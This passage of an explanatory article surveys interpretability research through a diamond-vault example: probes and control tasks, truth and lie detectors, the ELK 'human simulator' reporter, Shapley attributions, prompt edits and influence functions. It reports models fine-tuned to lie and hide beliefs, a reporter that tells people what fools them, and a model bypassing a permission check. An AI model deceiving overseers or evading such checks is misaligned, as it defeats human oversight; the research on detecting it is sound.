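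After one "occupied" report and an hour's wait, the probability of the diamond is 0.444 and that of the copy is 0.296. They still add up to 0.74, so the next report is again "occupied" with probability 0.644. The split stays at 60 to 40 whatever the sensor reports, so it never affects a prediction, and an ideal predictor needs only the total. A world with a 90 to 10 split, or one in which the diamond was never there, would produce the same reports with the same probabilities. These worlds have the same predictive states, so analysing those states can't show which world is real, just as the predictions for two cameras couldn't distinguish a diamond from a picture.

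Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) give a formal version of this in *AI in a vat*. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which may be unable to tell that its signals come from a computer and not from an ordinary outside world. They consider testers who want to place an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. They define an interface as the full set of probabilities for what the agent will observe, given each possible sequence of its actions. Any process that produces those probabilities is a world model for that interface. Many processes do, and no agent, however capable, can distinguish them through the interface.

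To find what an agent can learn, Rosas and colleagues merge all histories that give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible course of action. Each group of merged histories is one state of a model called the ε-transducer. They prove that any world model whose states contain only information from the past reduces to the ε-transducer when its equivalent states are merged. Two ideal predictors might start with different ideas of what is in the vault, but as long as both predict the interface correctly, their beliefs reduce to the same ε-transducer.

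Which worlds count as equivalent depends on the interface. A scale, like the pressure plate in Christiano's toy world, would put the diamond and a lighter copy into different predictive states, but a copy that weighed the same as the diamond would share its state.

The theorem describes the information a predictor must keep, but a real network may keep more. Networks with the same predictive states can still have different weights, like the predictors with one merged quantity or two separate ones, so the theorem does not rule out the Alignment Research Center's approach.

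Rosas and colleagues also show that no single world model is best for every purpose. The ε-transducer is the smallest model that an agent could compute from its observations as they arrive, but it can be much larger than the process that generates them. For example, the pedestal is either occupied or empty, but its predictor needs four belief states after two reports and more after three. Testers can often save memory by allowing "probabilities" below zero. Such a model still gives the right probabilities for observations, but nobody can run it forward to see what its hidden states do, and those states are very hard to interpret.

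Testers can use other models to work backwards from a bad outcome to the earlier conditions that probably led to it. Not every world model can run in reverse and still produce the same interface, but testers can also calculate beliefs about the starting condition from later observations. In the vault, this would help them find out when the diamond probably disappeared, if the model has a separate state for the diamond. The sensor's reports can't supply that distinction, so the testers would need some other record of what was on the pedestal.

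## Comparing internal states with recorded facts

Suppose again that the guards check the vault every evening and record whether the diamond is there. Each entry is a checked label, a record of whether a statement is true that someone has verified independently of the model. With enough of these labels, researchers can train a probe to read the presence of the diamond from the predictor's internal states:

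1. Run the predictor on each night's footage and record its activations at one layer. These form a list of numbers, a.
2. Attach the night's label, 1 if the diamond was there and 0 if it wasn't.
3. Fit a classifier to most of the nights. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights and b until the probabilities are close to the labels.
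4. Test the probe on the remaining nights.

For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5, then z = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the probability is 0.88.

With a language model, true and false statements take the place of the nights, and the probe receives the model's activations rather than the text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these activations usually come from the last word of a statement, because the activations at earlier words contain no information about the words that follow.

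Fitting a probe doesn't change the model. If the probe does well on the held-out nights, the activations contain information about the diamond that this kind of probe can extract. But the probe may have done most of the computation itself, and the model may not use the information.

### Control tasks

A large enough network could learn to find the diamond in the raw camera images without using the predictor. A probe could also learn this task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

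They proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

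| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In the language model studied, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

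*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes this measure. It tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80% lower than on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. Activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its random tag.

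Researchers now often design controls to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying one of a model's hidden states into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still did better than this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

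The vault's owner could do the same. If the diamond is mostly out of the vault on Saturdays, a probe might just detect the day of the week. Shuffling the labels among Saturdays, and separately among the other days, would show how well a probe can do from the day alone.

### Whether the model uses the information

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. But the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but he believes the opposite and invests his own money accordingly. Likewise, a probe may turn activations into accurate answers that don't affect what the model does.

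Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy on held-out cases bears only on the first condition. To test the second, researchers change the activations in the direction that the probe reads and check whether the model's output changes as it should if the fact were different.

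### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of both steps is a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes succeeded, but linear probes did poorly.

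In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
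| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained model gets 37% at best. The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 46% of the squares are empty, averaged over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the others would score about 73%.

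The two linear probes differ because a linear probe cannot work out whether a disc is black from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe that reads m and t computes um + vt + b, for some weights u and v and a constant b, and outputs "black" when the total is positive. The total must be positive for m = t = 1 and for m = t = −1. Adding these two totals gives 2b, so b must be positive. The total must be negative in the two cases where m and t differ. Adding those totals also gives 2b, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction. A non-linear probe avoids this because it can combine m and t itself.

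Nanda and colleagues used the same directions for the intervention. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the moves wrongly included or omitted.

| Change to the board | Errors without intervention | Errors with intervention |
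|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

So the model uses the board state that the probe reads. Li and colleagues had already shown this with a more complicated edit, even for boards that no legal game could reach. But a probe can also read a board state that the model doesn't use. A linear probe works even on an Othello model with a single layer, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a review of this research, notes that shallow models fail to use the representation causally.

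The board state explains only part of how the eight-layer model predicts moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler ways to find a legal move when few empty squares remain. Changing the board state still changes its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method.

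They take the colour labels as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". The legal moves depend on whose turn it is, though someone watching the game would naturally label the pieces black and white. The owner of the vault faces the same difficulty. A linear probe for "diamond present" may fail even though the predictor tracks the diamond in other terms, and a large non-linear probe may succeed only because it assembles the concept from parts that the predictor never combines.

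### Truth and the word "not"

Othello has a board that anyone can check. Researchers also want a general probe for truth that works on statements nobody has checked. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and had similar success. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy at the model's last layer.

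| Subject | Original statements | Negations, after training on other subjects without negations | Negations, after training that included the originals and negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original, which for scientific facts would be about 17% of the time. The probe's accuracy of 40.8% is between the two, which suggests that it often classified a negation the same way as the original.

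Levinstein and Herrmann ran a second test with Contrast-Consistent Search. The probe's accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and it can't score below 50%, because researchers count the better of its two readings. At the last layer, it gave the original statements an average probability of 0.968 and the negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect the negation, although the researchers had normalised the activations to hide it.

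More varied training data can probably fix this particular failure, as Levinstein and Herrmann expected. *Truth is Universal*, a later response to their result, reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Their other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a probe trained to predict labels may learn a property other than truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they can settle, and among those statements "true" nearly coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers can exclude some of these by choosing better examples, but not all of them, because the examples that would separate "true" from "accepted by the scientific community" are the ones on which scientists are wrong. If a mistaken common belief gets into the labels,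 a probe that follows common belief will score higher than one that follows the truth.

### Tests on lying models

Some of the newest tests apply probes to a model's own statements to detect when it asserts something it believes to be false. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from pairs of contrasting prompts. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest statements. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

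Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then compared four detectors on two kinds of lying. For prompted lying, they instructed or pressured models to give false answers to trivia questions that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For trained lying, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One of these models chose feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this one wrote openly that the user was female, which was evidence that its denial was a lie.

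The table gives the results for trained lying as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest statements. The first three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lying by the original models.

| Detector | Trained lying |
|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.50 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.52 |
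| Probe trained on the model's response to "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | 0.82 |

The last result makes that detector look better than it is, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The summary in *Did you lie?* helps explain the other three results. When the researchers only prompted a model to keep the gender secret, the first two detectors still failed, so they don't work on this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version and failed only after fine-tuning. The subject of the lie was the same in both versions, but the model had come to tell it in a different way.

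These tests also show how hard it is to verify labels for what a model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the statement, or it may produce it as a reflex. In seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of the supposed hidden beliefs. On 17% to 27% of questions, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, confessed to hidden goals and similar faults that nobody had trained into it. Some earlier results, good and bad, may therefore rest on wrong labels. Better labels are hard to get because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Any test of this kind can therefore include only lies that someone has detected in some other way.

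Probes should also be compared with the simpler method of asking the model. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82 across tests that included lies they had been fine-tuned to tell. The researchers' best method, which put the question to a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

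### The translator and the simulator

ARC's work on the vault raises a problem similar to Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the predictor, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is going on. People can't label the difficult cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does. The weak AI may tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people notice.

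Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own account of the scene into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
- The human simulator takes only the video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

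| Case | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | Present | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy tampering that people notice | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| Tampering that nobody can notice | Gone | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss and the labels give no reason to choose the translator. The simulator may even have a lower loss. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,990.

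The argument depends on where the labels come from. If a guard opened the vault on a night of hidden tampering, he would write "gone", and that label would count against a reporter that simulates people who only watch the video. But a reporter could still simulate the guard, who might also be fooled by a glass copy on the pedestal. Better inspection makes people harder to fool, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity when a plan still fools them.

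In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make training produce the translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. For each main group of proposals, ARC described a case in which training could still produce a dishonest reporter.

One group wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary. If the diamond is safe on one night and stolen on another, but the video is the same, the translator gives different answers and the simulator doesn't. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick, for each night, one of the scenes a person would consider possible.

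Another proposal was that trainers could encourage continuity by penalising a reporter for changing its answer sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, until on the tenth it rises between two frames and the camera misses the movement. The translator answers almost identically for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe" and would be penalised. ARC replied that a predictor might store its account of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then be a small change in its state but a large change in the world it describes, so trainers would penalise the translator.

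These cases show that labels don't guarantee an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. Researchers can investigate this by experiment.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that had learned the right answers but sometimes gave wrong ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 was labeled true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

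The researchers trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's questions only. In her contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels couldn't determine which of the two a probe would learn. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output differ.

Most probes followed the correct answer. The best method, a linear probe trained on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's errors would have had an AUROC of about 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method recovered.

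| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on pairs of prompts | 75% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations | 69% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, trained on all questions | 15% |

Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched whatever the model was about to output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer. They could identify this layer from Alice's questions alone. For one model, mixing ten or more styles of prompt reduced the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%, but ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought it back to 61%.

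Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case lay from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector was trained without examples of Bob's errors, but it flags unusual activations without explaining them, so the result is little evidence for Christiano's proposal.

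The quirky models are good evidence that a probe trained on cases where a model's output matches the truth can still track the truth when the output is false. However, the conditions were favourable, because the models had probably learned many of the correct answers before they were taught Bob's errors, and the probes were trained and tested on the same kinds of question. Probes did much worse on the lying models of Cooney and colleagues, so this result may not carry over to other models.

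The experiment also doesn't rule out the human simulator. An informed person could answer all of Mallen and colleagues' questions correctly, whichever name was in the prompt, so a probe that tracks what an informed person would say would have passed as well as one that tracks the truth. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases in which the model is right, informed people are wrong, and someone can still check the answer. The owner of the vault could create such cases by hiding the pressure plate's readings from the people who label the nights, then staging thefts that fool them on video. If the probe outputs "gone" on those nights, it isn't simulating the people who supplied its labels.

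## Tracing outputs to input features and training documents

A probe can show that a predictor's internal states track the diamond, but not how information about the diamond reached them. That information comes partly from the current input, such as tonight's footage, and partly from training, which fitted the weights to records of past nights. Researchers trace an output to its input by assigning each input feature a share of the output, or by changing the input and running the model again. They trace it to training by estimating what the model would have predicted if a particular record had been missing from the training data.

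### Dividing an output among the inputs

A feature attribution divides a model's output into shares credited to each input feature. One of the most popular rules for this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in earnings when they join. Since this depends on who joined earlier, the rule averages over every possible order:

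φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of members, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which the members can join. S is the set of members who joined before member i, and v(S) is what S earns without the others. For a model, the members are the input features, and v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

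A model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so we have to fill in the features outside S. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways to do this:

- Conditioning fills in values that tend to occur together with the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Intervening sets the known features to their values and draws the rest from their usual distribution, as if they were unrelated to the known ones. This is written v(S) = E[f(X) | do(x_S)].

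Suppose the vault's two cameras each report one number, the brightness at the pedestal. The readings, x₁ and x₂, are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. Tonight both are 1. The predictor outputs the first reading and does not use the second, so f(x) = x₁.

The expected output is 0 if we know neither reading and 1 if we know x₁. The two methods disagree only when we know x₂ alone. If we condition, a reading of 1 on the second camera makes a high reading on the first more likely, so the expected output is 0.8. If we intervene, x₂ does not affect x₁, so the expected output stays at 0.

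| | Credit to camera 1 | Credit to camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, camera 1 joins first | 1 | 0 |
| Conditioning, camera 2 joins first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Conditioning, average** | **0.6** | **0.4** |
| Intervening, either order | 1 | 0 |

Conditioning therefore gives 40% of the credit to a camera that the predictor never uses.

### The dispute over conditioning

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. Using a similar example with two binary inputs that always match, they argue that a feature the function ignores should get no credit. They reason causally, distinguishing an object's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Whatever the causal relations in the world, the entered numbers cause the output, so we can intervene by changing one number without changing the others and measure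 the effect.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reply in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that intervening tests the model on inputs that would never occur. It fills in missing features by splicing together parts of different cases, and a model's output on such a mixture may be meaningless. In one experiment, they trained a detector to find outliers among cases with 20 readings each. All the readings in an ordinary case agreed, apart from some noise, while the first five in an outlier contradicted the other 15. The detector was always right, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give those five readings the five largest shares. Intervening failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was more, because the splicing itself had created contradictory readings. Conditioning made far fewer errors.

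Frye and colleagues also showed that intervening can hide a bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to stop depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. Intervening gave sex no credit in the new network, while conditioning gave similar explanations for both networks.

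In the camera example, if the two readings always matched, f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ would give the same output on every real night. Intervening would give all the credit to the first camera for f(x) = x₁ and to the second camera for f(x) = x₂. Conditioning would split the credit equally between the cameras for both functions, because it uses only inputs that actually occur.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between intervening and conditioning depends on the question. For example, a person who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict defaults from real loan data, then reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the feature that had the largest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much further when the Shapley values were computed by intervening, because conditioning had given credit to features that the model didn't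 use.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about the particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out. But intervening did about as well when used with a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas conditioning took six hours to compute. Conditioning also requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds it highly sensitive to sparse data.

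Intervening shows which inputs the model's output responds to, and conditioning shows which inputs carry information about the output. Both answers are correct for the census network, which had stopped using the sex feature but still treated men and women differently. Confusing the two could mislead the vault's owner, who might see that the second camera had 40% of the credit and assume that a thief would have to fool both cameras, when a picture in front of the first would be enough.

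Neither method shows whether a feature causes anything in the world. Conditioning gives credit to a gene that only correlates with one of the 40, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that importance measures need causal context for this reason. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to fill in the missing features, using knowledge that someone has to supply about how the inputs affect one another. If a common cause produces the correlation, as the diamond does for the cameras, this method gives the same result as intervening, and the second camera gets no credit. The diamond itself gets no credit under any of the three methods because it isn't an input.

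### Editing the prompt

Researchers can directly test a claimed cause of a language model's output by changing a phrase in the prompt and running the model again. This is also an intervention, but a well-chosen edit leaves a text that someone might have written, so it avoids the unrealistic mixtures that worried Frye and colleagues.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments at Anthropic. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so given 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" probably misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.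 Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error.

Their system finds such cases automatically. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. For each case it selects, the second model tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted".

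Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured results to test other methods of explanation. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's activations. Two describe the activations in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features.

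None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two studied models and for predictors from three companies, and attempts to get more out of the tools didn't help. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the phrase in the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. For one tool, an explicit statement that the phrase caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the true claims.

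This matters because Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), a post about the experiments, discusses a claim from one such report that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the check had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate. The post concludes that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. It adds that most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated behaviour. The test excluded methods that alter activations, since those would come close to running the experiment itself.

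Asking the model doesn't avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became much better at it, even on types of prompt they had not seen in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The models had apparently learned general facts about how they behave, and showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

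A successful edit shows that the output depends on the edited phrase, but not how. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. They treat only the measured effects as correct, not the written explanations.

The vault's owner can replace the diamond in the footage with an empty pedestal and check that the prediction changes, but this shows only that the predictor responds to the image of a diamond. Edits can separate two possible causes only if the causes leave different traces in the input, and a real diamond and a good picture of one look the same in the footage.

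### The influence of a training record

To measure how much a training record contributed to a prediction, we could remove the record, train the model again and compare the two predictions. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training record z on a prediction z′ as

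I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

The terms are as follows:

- θ\* is the list of the model's final weights.
- L is the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to what the text or footage actually contains.
- ∇L(θ\*, z) is the gradient of the loss on the training record. It lists how much that loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and so describes how the record pulls on the weights.
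- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move away from θ\*. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the record's pull into a shift in the weights. The shift is large in directions where the other records hardly constrain the weights, and small where they hold them firmly.
- ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ is the gradient for the prediction we want to explain. Multiplying by it turns the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on that prediction.

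If the score is positive, removing the record would make the prediction worse, so the record helped. The score divided by the number of records, n, estimates the resulting change in loss.

We can check the formula on a model with a single weight, θ, trained on 100 temperature readings with an average of 3. Its loss on a reading z is ½(θ − z)², so training sets θ to 3. The gradient for a reading is θ − z and the Hessian is 1. We want to know which readings helped the model predict a new reading of 5, where the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2.

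| Reading removed | Its gradient | Influence | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −3 | 6 | +0.060 | +0.061 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

The prediction gets worse without the reading of 6 because that reading had moved the weight towards 5, whereas the reading of 1 had moved it away from 5.

The calculation is much harder for a large network. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is usually false for neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard corrections change what the score measures. Even exact retraining is an imperfect standard, because its result varies with the random choices made in training. Removing one document at a time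 can also miss the effects of groups. If two documents state the same fact, the model may lose it only when both are removed.

### Which documents support a factual answer

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a language model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland because it was trained on documents that say so. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained a second one on the same text after removing sentences related to the facts the first had learned. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that entity was very common.

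The first model had learned roughly 660 of 3,221 facts that were well represented in the text. The second model failed on only 261 of these, so it could still answer about 400 questions even though its training text had been filtered to remove the sentences containing the answers. The filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual names, but a model can also guess from related facts or from which answers are common.

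Sindlinger and colleagues then used influence functions to find the sentences behind the 261 facts that the second model had lost. With a method called K-FAC, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments' high scores partly to their adjustment for gradient size, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. A few sentences contained neither entity but used the same phrase as the question, such as "capital of".

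These scores may still be correct. A sentence that mentions only Warsaw makes "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general, and such sentences are much more common than those that mention both entities. But someone who took the top documents as the model's evidence for the fact would often be mistaken. In larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, earlier researchers found a document supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

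Influence functions did better on some rules of grammar. For each rule, Sindlinger and colleagues again trained one model with the relevant sentences and one without. They ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct form than the incorrect one. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search found such sentences every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also shows that the pronoun has to match "the boy".

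Reasoning is harder to study in this way because the experiment depends on filtering out the sentences that have a given property, and no particular set of sentences contains the ability to work through a problem. The reflexives suggest that a model can learn a general rule from many texts that only partly illustrate it, and the same may be true of reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite evidence that influence functions pick out more abstract similarities in larger models. Their own models were small, and they trained each one only once.

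### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers keep developing ways to estimate influence with less computation. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three. The simplest ignores the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian of each layer by combining two smaller matrices. K-FAC was the most consistent overall, though TrackStar did slightly better on facts, and the simplest method did worst. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets researchers explain any behaviour they can express as a smooth function of the weights, not only the loss on one answer.

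A common check is the linear datamodeling score, which tests whether a method can predict the results of retraining on different parts of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method that saves storage by compressing the gradients. The test works as follows:

1. Choose 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half of it, and train a model on each.
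2. For a given test passage, add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset. A higher total predicts a lower loss on the passage.
3. Rank the 100 models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

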